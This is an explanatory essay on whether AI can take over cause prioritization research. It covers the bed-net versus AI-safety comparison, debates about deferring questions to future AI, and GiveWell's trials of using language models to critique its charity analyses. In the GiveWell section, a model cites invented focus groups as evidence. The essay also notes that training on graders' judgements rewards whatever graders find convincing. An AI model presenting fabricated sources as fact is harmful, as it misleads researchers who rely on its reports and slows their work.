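# Can AI Automate Cause Prioritization and Philosophical Research?

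## What is cause prioritization research, and which parts of it might AI do?

Cause prioritization is research that compares problems, and ways of working on them, by how much good extra resources would do. A donor with a million dollars might spend it on malaria, the welfare of farmed chickens or preventing the next pandemic, and researchers try to work out which would do the most good and by how much. The field developed within effective altruism, a movement of donors, charity workers and academics trying to do the most good with limited money and time. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, uses "global priorities research" as another name for cause prioritization. In a narrower sense, the term means the academic form of cause prioritization, which draws mainly on philosophy and economics. Macrostrategy, which overlaps with both, is research on the largest questions about humanity's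 future and what to do about them now, such as how a period of explosive AI progress might unfold or what a good long-run future would contain.

AI systems already do some of researchers' work in these fields, such as reading papers, building spreadsheets, making forecasts and drafting arguments. If they soon do most of the research well and cheaply, some questions that people work on today could wait. How many depends on which parts of the research AI can take over, and an example is the easiest way to see what the parts are.

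### Bed nets against AI safety

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) worked through a comparison of this kind in *The case for strong longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. The strong version, which they defend, holds that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. As a good example of helping people now, they chose insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect sleeping children from the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives on average. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, reports a similar recent figure on its grant page *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026). It expects a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to avert 67,000 deaths, or one for about every $4,100.

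AI safety research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend, has no comparable price. Greaves and MacAskill estimated one from guesses they consider cautious. They assumed a 0.1 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction this century. (The median answer in a survey of AI researchers at the time was 5 percent.) They also assumed that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert the catastrophe in 1 percent of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Multiplying 0.1 percent by 1 percent gives a risk reduction of one in 100,000 for the $1 billion, or one in a trillion for each $100.

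What a one-in-a-trillion reduction is worth depends on how many lives the catastrophe would prevent. Greaves and MacAskill tried three figures. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ expected future lives, which leans on the chance that people or digital minds settle space. The lowest, 10¹⁴, is roughly what ten billion people per century would add up to if humanity stayed on Earth for a million years. They ran the same sum for pandemic preparedness and for asteroid detection, with these results in lives (or the equivalent in value) per $100:

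| Expected future lives | Bed nets | AI safety | Pandemic preparedness | Asteroid detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.025 | 1 trillion | 200 million | 300,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.025 | 1 million | 200 | 0.3 |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.025 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |

In the bottom row, which excludes the astronomically large futures, asteroid detection does much worse than bed nets and pandemic preparedness does slightly worse, but AI safety still does 4,000 times better. Yet the data are best for asteroids, since NASA has tracked most of the big ones and knows what the tracking cost, while Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence in the case of AI safety. AI safety would lose its lead if $1 billion averted the catastrophe in about one case in 400,000, rather than the one in 100 they supposed, and no measurement rules that out. Their inputs are also dated, because when they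 wrote, the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk spent under $30 million a year on it. Anyone repeating the calculation now would have to re-estimate the effect of another $1 billion.

Besides estimates, the comparison needs ethical assumptions: that a future life counts as much as a present one, that the value of a population is the sum of the welfare in it, and that a tiny probability of an enormous benefit is worth the probability times the benefit. Greaves and MacAskill argue that their conclusion holds under many changes to these assumptions, but they allow that it may depend on how one treats tiny probabilities. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* reaches the opposite ranking. Contractualism, as the essay uses it, weighs individuals' claims against one another without adding them up. Any particular future person has only a minute chance of ever existing, and so has a minute claim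 on our help, whereas a child in a malarial region has a strong one. Bed nets therefore rank higher, even if future people matter as much as present people. Because the disagreement is about moral theory, new facts about malaria or AI would not settle it.

### Who does this work

Prioritization within a single cause now guides large sums of money. Coefficient Giving announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it would put $1 billion into GiveWell's recommendations this year, up from the $175 million it had promised seven months earlier. GiveWell's researchers mostly compare health and income programmes with each other, using common units and a large body of field data.

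Comparing causes is harder than comparing options within one, partly because some uncertainties affect only choices between causes. For example, how much a chicken's suffering matters is irrelevant to a choice between two campaigns for chickens, but it can decide a choice between helping chickens and helping children. Few people work on such comparisons. *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, an essay from about 2020, argued that nearly a decade of effective altruism had produced deep research within causes and very little between them. Its explanations were that organisations reach a view about the best cause and then specialise in it, funders assume somebody else is already comparing causes, hardly anyone knows enough ethics, economics, history and international relations to do it well, and a new research group has no obvious way to turn its findings into changes in funding.

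The field has since lost its best-known academic centre, the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which closed at the end of July 2025. The institute ran workshops, fellowships and lecture series in philosophy and economics. According to *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, probably only dozens of people do dedicated work on the macrostrategy questions relevant to AI. AI tools could more than double the labour in a field that small without being exceptionally capable.

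### Now or later

Longtermists disagree about when to spend resources. Urgent longtermists, as the EA Forum defines them, find it plausible that we live at a "hinge of history", when people have unusually high influence over the long-term future, so they want to spend altruistic resources fairly quickly. Patient longtermists expect a more influential time to come and think our main task is to prepare for it. 80,000 Hours' *The emerging school of patient longtermism* describes Benjamin Franklin as an early example and presents MacAskill's argument that ours is not the most influential time ever, along with an argument for saving and growing resources to spend later. In their paper on strong longtermism, Greaves and MacAskill argue that even if no project available today were better than distributing bed nets, society could still set up a fund to wait for a better opportunity, or pay for research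 into which projects would work, provided that later governments and donors took notice of the results.

That reply assumes that research done now is worth having later. Later altruists with better tools might be able to redo today's research with far less work. If so, a philosopher who spends three years on the moral weight of chickens may save later researchers only an afternoon of work. The case for deferring a question to later researchers with much better AI depends on when somebody needs the answer and whether the tools will arrive in time. 80,000 Hours grants that AI may make macrostrategy easier but thinks it unwise to count on that happening soon, because AI abilities develop so unevenly.

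People can be patient about answering questions without being patient about spending money. For example, someone who thinks the next ten years are decisive, and wants to spend all their money in that time, has an excellent reason to defer every question that doesn't need an answer by then.

### Five tasks

The bed-net comparison involves at least five kinds of work, and there is no reason to expect AI to be equally good at all of them.

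Literature synthesis means finding what others have established and deciding how far to trust it. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes a lot of this work. GiveWell used its analysis of a systematic review of net trials to estimate that a year of effective protection cuts a child's risk of dying of malaria by 24 to 56 percent, depending on the place. It also gave equal weight to three sources that put the share of children in the country who die before the age of five at 6.8, 9.0 and 9.3 percent. GiveWell has also experimented with using AI to critique its research. There is far less to synthesise on the AI-safety side of the comparison, where the literature consists of arguments and some surveys of expert opinion.

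Cause prioritization also requires forecasting, because the value of a grant depends on what would have happened without it. The Congo grant pays for 92 million nets, but GiveWell estimates that it adds only 46 million. GiveWell expects that without the grant, the Global Fund, the largest funder of malaria programmes, would have bought nets with money it will now spend on delivery. It also thinks fighting and insecurity will probably prevent one or two of the planned campaigns, and it worries that other funders may give less once GiveWell dominates malaria prevention in the country. The equivalent forecasts for AI safety are the chance of catastrophe within a century and the number of people who would live afterwards if it did not happen.

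Quantitative modelling turns all this into a number. A cost-effectiveness model calculates the good done per unit of money from estimated inputs. GiveWell's best guess is that the Congo grant does about 16 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark. Its sensitivity analysis gives 5.4 times at the 25th percentile, just below its funding bar of 6, and 20.8 times at the 75th. The AI-safety model consists of a few multiplications, and one input ranges over ten orders of magnitude, so more modelling effort would not obviously improve it.

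Conceptual analysis means making a claim precise, working out what follows from it and checking whether an argument holds. Greaves and MacAskill, for example, faced the objection that the effects of our actions "wash out", fading so fast that near-term benefits dominate. They answered with the idea of a persistent state, a condition that the world tends to stay in for an extremely long time once it gets there. Extinction is one, and the survival of humanity may be another. If we can now shift the odds between a better and a worse persistent state, the effects do not fade. Collecting data would not produce this idea, but whether any real action fits it is an empirical question.

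Finally, researchers need value judgements to combine these pieces. GiveWell (2025) publishes its own, which it calls moral weights. Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1, saving a newborn as 84 and saving a five-year-old as 134. In early 2019, when the weights came mainly from the personal values of staff, averting a child's death counted as 48 and an adult's as 85. GiveWell then paid for a survey of about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya, who valued young children's lives much more highly than adults', and it changed the weights for both children and adults to 100. It later used a survey of about 70 large donors to adjust the weights for age. GiveWell calls the weights ultimately subjective and says it is still unsatisfied with how it sets them. It also says that doubling the weight on consumption could lift some income programmes over the funding bar.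 These weights only compare people alive now, so including AI safety in the comparison also requires deciding how to count people who may never exist.

### AI tools, and why they learn some tasks faster

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. An agent is a language model working in a loop. It takes a step, such as running a search or code, reads the result and chooses the next step, sometimes continuing for hours. "Deep research" tools are agents for literature work. They search the web to answer a user's question, read what they find and write a report with citations.

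Much of the further training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, something scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring approaches more likely. This requires scores that are correct and easy to produce. They are often available in mathematics and programming, where software can check a formal proof line by line or run a program against a set of tests. There is no such test for an essay on whether tiny probabilities of vast benefits should guide our giving. Developers can ask people or other models to grade the essay, but then training favours whatever graders find convincing, and philosophers have accepted many false arguments.

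A question is verifiable, then, if an experiment, proof check or later event will settle it in practice, and hard to verify if nothing of the kind will. Nearly all of the five tasks involve both kinds of question. Anyone can check whether a trial report contains the effect that a summary attributes to it, but it is a matter of judgement whether tissue samples from children in Sierra Leone are a fair guide to deaths in the Congo, which GiveWell had to consider. By 2030 everyone will know what the Global Fund spent on nets, whereas no event will ever show that the chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.1 percent rather than 5 percent. Software catches a spreadsheet error more easily than a consideration that the modeller left out. Greaves and MacAskill prove in an appendix that a simpler claim about the ratio of far-future to near-future benefits supports their thesis, and a machine could check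 that proof, but not the ethical premises behind the simpler claim. Even with value judgements, a survey can establish what people in Ghana and Kenya prefer, though not how much weight a donor ought to give to their preferences or to the donor's own.

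## When does it make sense to leave a question to later AI?

Even if AI will one day answer a question better than any living researcher, someone may need the answer before then. Reasoning about when to wait predates useful AI research tools. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord examined how the value of an hour's work on existential risks (threats of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster) depends on when someone does it.

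His reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. A researcher who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may then discover that another risk mattered more, that she chose the wrong part of the AI problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. Someone who starts later knows more about the threat and may have better tools.

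Ord also gives four reasons for working early. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner prevents more wasted effort. People who acquire skills and influence early can use them for longer. Some work also leads to much more work later, and he thought an hour spent recruiting could well yield a hundred hours. Finally, some research has stages that must follow one another, so adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start. He was least sure of this last reason, because the business examples he knew suggested a lead of a couple of years at most.

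Ord found it quite plausible that specific research done straight away had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He assumed a long wait, putting most of the risk from AI 25 to 35 years away, because the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI in the expert survey he used was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. A researcher who waits only a few years learns less by waiting, so Ord's "less than a tenth" may not hold for such a short wait. But better tools, which he mentioned in passing, have become the main reason to wait.

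### The just-in-time argument

Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar (2026), in *Which questions can't we punt?*, built a whole research strategy on that reason. Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, posted the piece on the EA Forum on 23 February 2026. To punt a question is to defer it, and the questions are those of AI strategy, the part of macrostrategy that deals with AI. The argument runs as follows:

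1. AI strategy has more open questions than its researchers can answer in the time they have.
2. At some point AI uplift, together with growing human attention, will give humanity far more capacity for this research.
3. The research that people add today could then turn out to be worth orders of magnitude less, unless it helps before that point or makes the AI uplift come sooner or work better.
4. Researchers should therefore give priority to questions that bear on decisions people must make before the extra capacity arrives.

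Deferring some questions is useful because researchers are scarce, and time spent on a question that could wait leaves less for urgent ones. Vaintrob and her co-authors define "far more capacity" as a hundredfold increase over today, plus a month or two for the new capacity to produce results. Their rough guess is that this will take five years.

The argument depends most on its third step, which requires the extra capacity to arrive before the decision has to be made. Vaintrob and her co-authors assume some continuity in AI progress, so that small transformations tend to come before the corresponding large ones. On that assumption, people will have good AI advice about dividing up the resources of other galaxies, for example, well before anyone can reach them. But they acknowledge that the order in which AI gains its abilities is uncertain. If AI becomes capable of strategic research late,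 a great deal could happen before that help arrives, and humans would have to answer more of the questions themselves.

Longtermists often choose a question because so much will eventually depend on the answer. For issues that belong to a late stage of AI development, Vaintrob and colleagues would instead assume that a question should wait unless they had a positive reason to take it up now. They are also sceptical of planning backwards from a distant goal, because too much could happen in between for anyone to trust the conclusions.

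They add that waiting will keep producing more and better research labour even during extremely fast AI progress. The prospect of better AI would therefore always be a reason to wait longer, so it can't by itself determine when to stop. The deadline has to come from a decision that depends on the answer, and it may fall well before the event the question is about. One commenter on the post gave the example of monitoring and defences against biological threats. AI might enormously speed up research on strategy, which is almost pure thought, but other preparations have built-in delays. Anyone deciding which defences to build needs the answer early enough to build them.

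### What if the help does not come in time?

Twelve years after his essay, Ord wrote the main reply in the comments. He agreed that the argument would hold if people could tell for certain which topics would receive more than a hundred times as much work before anyone needed the results. But he objected that they cannot tell, and that this uncertainty weakens the argument a good deal.

Let p be the probability that later AI work overtakes today's work on a question in time. Let e be the fraction of its value that today's work keeps if that happens. With probability 1 − p the help fails to come and today's work keeps its full value. The expected value of working on the question now is therefore its value without any later AI help, multiplied by

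(1 − p) + pe

The value of e might be around 0.01 under a common assumption about research, that an extra hour's value is inversely proportional to the total hours people put into the topic. If the total ends up a hundred times larger, an extra hour is worth a hundredth as much. Ord assumed a 50 percent chance of help on that scale and a 50 percent chance of no appreciable help, which roughly halves the value of working now. The table gives the multiplier for other values.

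| Value that today's work keeps if AI help arrives (e) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.109 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.109 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.307 |

If there is an even chance that AI will later be able to help with a question, the expected value of working on it today is about the same whether that work would then keep a hundredth or a tenth of its value. If the chance is 99 percent, the expected value is more than five times higher for work that would keep a tenth. People who are nearly certain that AI help will come should therefore think hard about which work would keep its value, while people who put the chance at 50 percent can mostly ignore this.

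Halving the expected value of work on a question often doesn't change which question a person should study. Suppose a philosopher could spend a year on the moral weight of chickens, for a grant decision next year, or on how people should share out resources in space. The chicken work is worth 10, and the space work would be worth 30 if no AI help came, perhaps because the stakes are larger or she is unusually good at it. At p = 0.5, the expected value of the space work is 30 × 0.505, or about 15, so she should work on space even though that question can probably wait. At p = 0.9, it falls to about 3, and she should work on chickens. The two options are equally valuable at p ≈ 0.67. These numbers are invented, but Ord thinks the value of one person's work varies so widely between topics that the best topic of one kind will fairly often be more than twice as good as the best of another. He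 concludes that timing is an important factor in choosing a question but should not rule questions out by itself.

Ord said he was unsure how best to relax his assumption that AI will give either overwhelming help or none. There is a simple way if we keep the same assumption about returns. If AI multiplies the total work on a question by k before the deadline, today's work keeps 1/k of its value, so the multiplier is the average of 1/k, weighted by probability. With equal chances of no help, a tenfold increase and a hundredfold increase, the multiplier is (1 + 0.1 + 0.01)/3, or 0.37, and nine-tenths of that comes from the case with no help.

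### Dividing up a whole field's effort

A field with many researchers also has to decide how many should work on each question. Ord's answer assumes that x person-years of work on a question produce value proportional to log x, so one more person-year adds value proportional to 1/x.

Suppose question i has importance wᵢ, receives total effort xᵢ, and has multiplier mᵢ = (1 − pᵢ) + pᵢe. An extra unit of effort on it has expected value mᵢwᵢ/xᵢ. If this value is higher for one question than another, moving a researcher from the second to the first raises the total expected value. The best division therefore makes the value equal across all questions, so xᵢ is proportional to mᵢwᵢ. When the questions are equally important and e is near zero, effort should be proportional to 1 − pᵢ.

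Suppose, for example, that 100 researchers are to be divided among three new questions of equal importance. The first can't be deferred, and AI will overtake work on the other two with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The researchers are then split in the ratio 1 to 0.5 to 0.1, or about 62, 31 and 6. If the most deferrable question is three times as important as the others, its share rises to about 17. Ord pointed out that this leaves a lot of effort on late-stage questions, more than the small amount Vaintrob and her co-authors had in mind.

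The conclusion depends on how value grows with effort. If returns are logarithmic, every question gets some effort, because the first hours on a neglected topic are worth an enormous amount. If value grew with the square root of effort instead, each question's share of effort would be proportional to the square of 1 − p. A question with p = 0.9 would then get a hundredth of the effort of an equally important urgent one, rather than the tenth it gets under logarithmic returns. A question that yields nothing until someone has worked on it for several years might deserve either a serious project or no work at all.

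In a separate exchange about cause prioritization, Cotton-Barratt defended logarithmic returns as a good starting point for research and other fields where people do not yet know what a solution looks like. He thinks the assumption is less suitable where people understand the options well and care mostly about their direct effects. AI strategy fits the first description. However, its questions are rarely new, and Ord's result counts total effort, including work already done, so a topic that has already had more than its share should get no new researchers until the others catch up.

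### Planning for the worlds without AI help

When e is 0.01, the case in which help fails to arrive accounts for 99 percent of the expected value of present work at p = 0.5, and for about 92 percent at p = 0.9. Cotton-Barratt relied on this point when he replied to Ord on behalf of *Which questions can't we punt?* He accepted the arithmetic but doubted that a "haircut" on a topic's value was the right way to think about it. If present work on a deferrable question is valuable mainly in worlds without timely AI help, he argued, researchers might do better to explicitly assume that the help never comes and ask what work would be useful then.

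The value of effort in those worlds may differ from the naive estimate. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares early and late arrival of advanced AI by separating each scenario's probability from its leverage, the expected impact of effort within that scenario. Adding leverage to Ord's formula as a factor L on the first term gives (1 − p)L + pe. At p = 0.9, a leverage of 3 raises the multiplier from 0.11 to 0.31, and a leverage of 1/3 lowers it to 0.04. An error in L can therefore matter as much as a large error in p.

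Cotton-Barratt expects worlds without timely help to go significantly worse, but that does not show whether effort achieves more in them. If AI systems could design weapons and run factories but gave poor strategic advice, leaders might have only human analysis to rely on. But they might be too hurried to read it. Cotton-Barratt said he was unsure which worlds offer more leverage and saw quite a lot of considerations on each side. He thought one important kind of leverage was the chance to turn a world without timely help into one with it.

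Ord agreed that conditioning is technically correct. He found it fairly easy within a project, where an author can write as if no advanced AI adviser will be there when the issue arises. It is harder when choosing between projects. A paper on space resources written on that assumption would probably set out a few workable rules for governments to adopt unaided and omit the finer theory. Deciding whether to write the paper at all requires judging how governments without AI advice would behave and how much one more paper would influence them.

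### Can anyone be more than 90 percent sure?

A deferrable question must be about 9 times as valuable as an urgent one to compete with it at p = 0.9, and about 50 times as valuable at p = 0.99. If very high values of p are reasonable, the discount starts to work like the filter that Ord rejected.

Ord thinks it is hard for p to reach 90 percent, though possible for a few questions. He listed several ways the help could fail. The best systems might belong to a company that does not use them for this work, or does not let outsiders use them. People might need the analysis earlier than they expected, because new ideas take time to spread and win acceptance. Or AI might improve at engineering long before it improves at conceptual and philosophical work. His doubt about p fits his view, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, that the evidence does not settle when AI will begin to transform the world.

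Cotton-Barratt is more confident. He argues that very fast AI progress would bring advances on many fronts, and that some of the things people eventually want to do are much harder than others. Once a useful thing has become very easy, he thinks there is a better than 90 percent chance that somebody will do it, though he does not assume that people will do sensible things as soon as they become possible. He compares this to people living before the industrial revolution, who could reasonably have predicted that humanity would be much better able to think about space strategy before anyone went to the moon. He also considers AI tools for strategic analysis an obvious thing to build, and expects enough demand for them that work will be under way in some form before the most radical changes.

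The moon analogy strongly supports deferring questions about very distant projects, but it only covers capacity. Ord's first two worries are whether anybody applies that capacity to the right question and whether the people deciding hear the answer in time. The analogy also draws on about two centuries in which institutions had time to absorb what researchers learned, so it helps much less with decisions that might follow a few months after the tools arrive. For those decisions, Ord's limit of 90 percent looks about right, while 99 percent seems defensible for the division of galaxies.

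Failures would also tend to happen together. If AI remained weak at philosophy, it would be weak at hundreds of philosophical questions at once, and a company that kept its best system private would withhold help on all of them. If a field defers a hundred questions, each with a 90 percent chance of getting help from AI, it could get help on nearly all of them or on very few, so it should not plan on about ten failures.

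### A cheap first answer

Vaintrob and colleagues recommend a low-effort analysis even of questions they would defer, to produce a first-pass answer. This is partly a hedge in case they have misjudged which questions can wait. If the AI help failed to come, decision-makers would at least have something to start from.

With logarithmic returns, going from one week of work on a question to ten adds as much value as going from ten weeks to a hundred, which is a reason to take such quick looks. A first pass can also correct the estimate of p by showing that an issue will arise sooner than people thought. It has value of information when its result could change the decision to defer.

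In AI welfare, for example, such a check might find that some questions can wait while others are urgent. Vaintrob and her co-authors would postpone detailed questions about how companies should respond to AI systems' self-reports, unless large numbers of digital beings with moral standing are about to appear. One commenter agreed that those questions can wait but thought other work on AI welfare was much more urgent, because society may soon settle into bad norms for treating AI systems. That would be a case of lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse. A researcher with two weeks for the topic might do best to study which norms are forming and who is setting them, rather than the theory of digital minds.

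Researchers disagree about how much effort to put into hedges of this kind. Vaintrob and her co-authors treat the hedge as a low-effort first pass, whereas Ord's result implies keeping 6 of the 100 researchers in the earlier example on a question with a 90 percent chance of being overtaken. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord again favoured a balanced portfolio, though he agreed that work aimed at an early arrival of advanced AI has the special advantages of being more concrete and more neglected.

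### Will aligned AI solve everything else?

Some altruists take the idea of waiting much further and hold that nobody needs to work on malaria, factory farming or most other problems now, because aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend, will solve them. Much of the reply from Hayley Clatterbuck and her colleagues at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, concerns action, which is often held back by something other than a lack of intelligence. For example, excellent HIV treatments already exist, but Clatterbuck and her colleagues cite an estimate that political decisions in the United States will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030 by removing the money and infrastructure that deliver those treatments.

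Researchers at Rethink Priorities propose judging each project by what it needs in order to succeed. AI is less likely to complete a project alone if the project needs several kinds of progress (technical, economic, political, cultural), if AI is poor at some of them, or if opponents will have AI too. Factory farming, unlike malaria, has an industry that would use AI to defend it, and an AI aligned with most people's present preferences might make it cheaper and larger. When a commenter objected that new factories for alternative proteins could be built very quickly, one of the researchers conceded that building capacity was not a significant bottleneck and rested the case on social and legal resistance.

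They accept that research is more exposed to replacement, but they also see limits there. A report on foot infections in farmed chickens requires somebody to look at the chickens, and for a while it may be cheaper to pay people to do this than to fit barns with sensors. Ethical rules will restrict some experiments, especially on humans. They also doubt that AI will "solve philosophy", since moral disputes have persisted through millennia of work by very intelligent people, and a lack of intelligence probably does not fully explain this. That is a reason to expect less from AI, but a poor reason to do the philosophy now, because if more thinking cannot settle a dispute, today's philosophers will not settle it either.

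They also object that "AI will solve it" would apply equally to work on AI. Vaintrob and her co-authors accept that consequence in their just-in-time argument. They would postpone much of the work on aligning superintelligent systems for the same reason they would postpone work on space governance, so the objection counts only against people who don't apply the same discount to AI research.

A commenter suggested to Rethink Priorities the milder claim that AI cuts the value of work in other areas by 50 to 90 percent. Clatterbuck replied that a general discount of, say, 50 percent would also be too crude, because AI can make a problem worse or raise the stakes of decisions people take now. For example, restrictions on buying the ingredients of biological weapons do only moderate good while an attacker's main obstacle is knowing how to make a weapon. If AI supplies that knowledge, getting the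 ingredients becomes the main obstacle, and the restrictions do more good. The multiplier for work of that kind can be greater than one, which Ord's formula allows only if L is also greater than one.

Other commenters pointed out that Rethink Priorities had not addressed the strongest case for AI work, which is that it could be worth far more than work on malaria even if AI took nothing away from the value of bed nets. Discounting for later help can't settle that question, because it requires a comparison between causes like the one Greaves and MacAskill made. Another commenter noted that bed nets last only about three years, so a donor has little reason to hold back unless AI will transform malaria control within about four years.

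## How well can AI review evidence and criticise charity research?

From August to November 2023, about five GiveWell researchers red teamed GiveWell's own analysis of four top charities, which means they deliberately looked for errors and omissions. They spent two weeks on each charity. In *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024), the team roughly guessed that the problems it found could add $5 million to $40 million of grants over the next year and remove a similar amount, out of about $325 million. GiveWell doesn't have enough staff to red team everything it funds, so in 2025 it tried using language models to do it.

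### GiveWell's experiment

The trial ran from May to September 2025 and covered six kinds of programme. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes a process with three steps:

1. Researchers used the Deep Research feature of OpenAI's ChatGPT 5 Pro to compile a 15-to-20-page overview of the academic literature. They added GiveWell's published report on the programme and internal material, such as grant documents and transcripts of calls with experts.
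2. They gave all of this to a model and asked for criticisms. The model had to list 20 to 30 without filtering them, check whether GiveWell's report already dealt with each one, estimate how much each could change the programme's cost-effectiveness, and keep the best 15.
3. The researchers responsible for the grants read the results and picked out the criticisms worth investigating.

GiveWell tried Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro for the second step, and found ChatGPT the most consistently useful. Staff spent about 75 minutes on each programme, with 15 minutes to collect the material and run the prompts and an hour to read the output.

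About 85 percent of the critiques misunderstood GiveWell's work or seemed unlikely to affect its conclusions. GiveWell's accounts of the six programmes give these approximate counts:

| Programme | Critiques | Worth investigating | Of these, new to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment in pregnancy | 15 | 3 | 2 |
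| Malaria vaccines | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine for children | not stated (three runs) | 3 | 0 |
| Insecticide-treated bed nets | 15 | 3 | 1 |

Leaving out the seasonal medicine, 14 of about 85 critiques were worth investigating, and only 6 of those were new. GiveWell's staff had already thought of the other 8, but the material they gave the model did not mention them, so these rediscoveries are good evidence that a model can find real problems. Across all six programmes, GiveWell got one new concern for roughly every 75 minutes of staff time. That is very little time compared with ten weeks of work per charity, but GiveWell did not expect the AI's critiques to cause major changes in its grants.

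One of the new concerns was about GiveWell's model of malnutrition treatment, which relies on children's weight before and after. A child's measured weight fluctuates with hydration, the time of day and measurement error, and programmes admit children when they are at their worst. Children selected for very low measurements will tend to weigh more the next time even without treatment, an effect called regression to the mean. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate. The model also leaves out some benefits of the programmes, such as antibiotics and medical referrals, which may partly offset the error. GiveWell is looking for a different way to model the treatment.

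The new critique of bed nets was that better housing might explain some of the fall in malaria that people attribute to nets. GiveWell found this plausible but was unsure what it implied. A net might cut the bites a child gets from 12 a night to 3 in a poor house, and from 3 to none in a better one, and GiveWell doesn't know which reduction prevents more deaths. The critique did point to a broader problem, which is that GiveWell takes many of its inputs from a meta-analysis in which 18 of the 23 studies took place before 2000. Housing and mosquito species have changed since the trials, and people with electricity go to bed later, so GiveWell plans to review the adjustment it makes for differences between the trials and today.

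Other critiques cited invented evidence. One was that free chlorine dispensers might give local officials less reason to invest in piped water, and it cited focus groups held in Kenya and Malawi in 2024. When GiveWell's researchers asked about the focus groups, the model could not substantiate them, and a quick search found no trace of them. The concern was still reasonable, and GiveWell intends to ask local officials about it. Researchers therefore can't dismiss a critique just because its source is fake, which makes filtering slower. GiveWell also found that the models did not help filter their own results, and concluded that they are better for brainstorming than for checking facts.

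By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that about 30 percent of AI critiques were relevant, though it had not repeated its test systematically. It attributed the improvement mainly to newer models, which invented less and understood its work better. On the EA Forum, GiveWell called the improvement meaningful but too small to change how its researchers work.

### Why it helped most with syphilis

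The Deep Research tool found several studies on syphilis that GiveWell did not know about, but the models rarely produced anything GiveWell had not considered on bed nets, one of the programmes it has studied most. Brendan Phillips, a GiveWell researcher, commented on the EA Forum that he thinks this is because language models are much better at finding and summarising information than at original thought. He described the method as having a "SuperGoogle" research a topic and then look for places where GiveWell's report differs from the literature.

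That only works if there is a large literature that GiveWell has not yet absorbed. Syphilis met both conditions. Bed nets did not, because GiveWell had already read the research, and malaria vaccines did not, because they are too new to have been studied much. These conditions limit how much money the method can affect. By October 2025 GiveWell had directed almost $30 million to syphilis programmes, compared with over $380 million to bed nets. The conditions also suggest that the method would do little for a question such as the chance of an AI catastrophe, where there are few findings for an analyst to have missed.

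A commenter asked whether researchers would have learned as much by spending the same time reading the literature themselves. Phillips replied that GiveWell had not rigorously compared the two, but he thought the AI was worth using for syphilis and family planning and not for nets or vaccines. GiveWell later reviewed the syphilis literature itself and found studies that the Deep Research tool had missed, so the tool did not replace a proper search even on the topic where it did best.

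### An outside pipeline

GiveWell invited other people to try to do better, and a software developer responded with *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*. The developer argued that GiveWell's trouble came from asking one model to do everything in a single pass, and built a pipeline of separate agents with six stages:

1. One agent splits the programme into narrow topics.
2. Several investigators take one topic each, with a brief on the data GiveWell uses and the adjustments it already makes. They suggest possible problems.
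3. A verifier looks for evidence and checks every citation and factual claim.
4. Another agent runs code on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness spreadsheet to work out which input would change and by how much.
5. A pair of agents tests the remaining critiques by arguing over them.
6. A final agent writes up the results.

The developer ran this on water chlorination, using GiveWell's public material, for about $30 in model fees. The investigators produced 31 critiques, of which 30 passed the verifier and 28 (about 90 percent) survived the arguments. The developer reported no invented citations.

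This 90 percent is not comparable with GiveWell's 15 or 30 percent, because it is the share of critiques that the pipeline's own AI filters let through, rather than the share that researchers who know the programme well thought worth pursuing. The developer acknowledged that the filters might be too permissive, and later reported that every critique of bed nets had passed them. GiveWell's researchers found AI criticism least useful for bed nets, so this result is a reason to distrust the filters.

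A commenter pointed out that the two trials also used different models, GPT for GiveWell's preferred critiques and Claude for the pipeline, so a better model could explain some or all of any improvement. Another asked whether GiveWell's write-up had leaked into the analysis through training data or the agents' searches. The developer answered that the verifier, which checks the critiques, did not consult GiveWell, but this leaves open where the ideas came from. The pipeline's source materials included GiveWell's published AI critiques. One of the pipeline's four "critical" findings, that the parasite *Cryptosporidium* resists chlorine, had already appeared in those critiques, though without a verified citation or a link to the cost-effectiveness model.

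Checking citations in a separate step is still sensible, and $30 is little compared with the cost of researchers' time. The obvious test would be to run both methods on the same model, shuffle the critiques and have GiveWell's researchers grade them without knowing which method produced each.

GiveWell has since built a multi-agent system of its own. Most of its agents play different critics, or "personas", and a few do quality control. Phillips says it performs better than the 2025 version but has given no figures. He also predicted that a preliminary AI review would be worthwhile for almost all programmes by the end of 2026.

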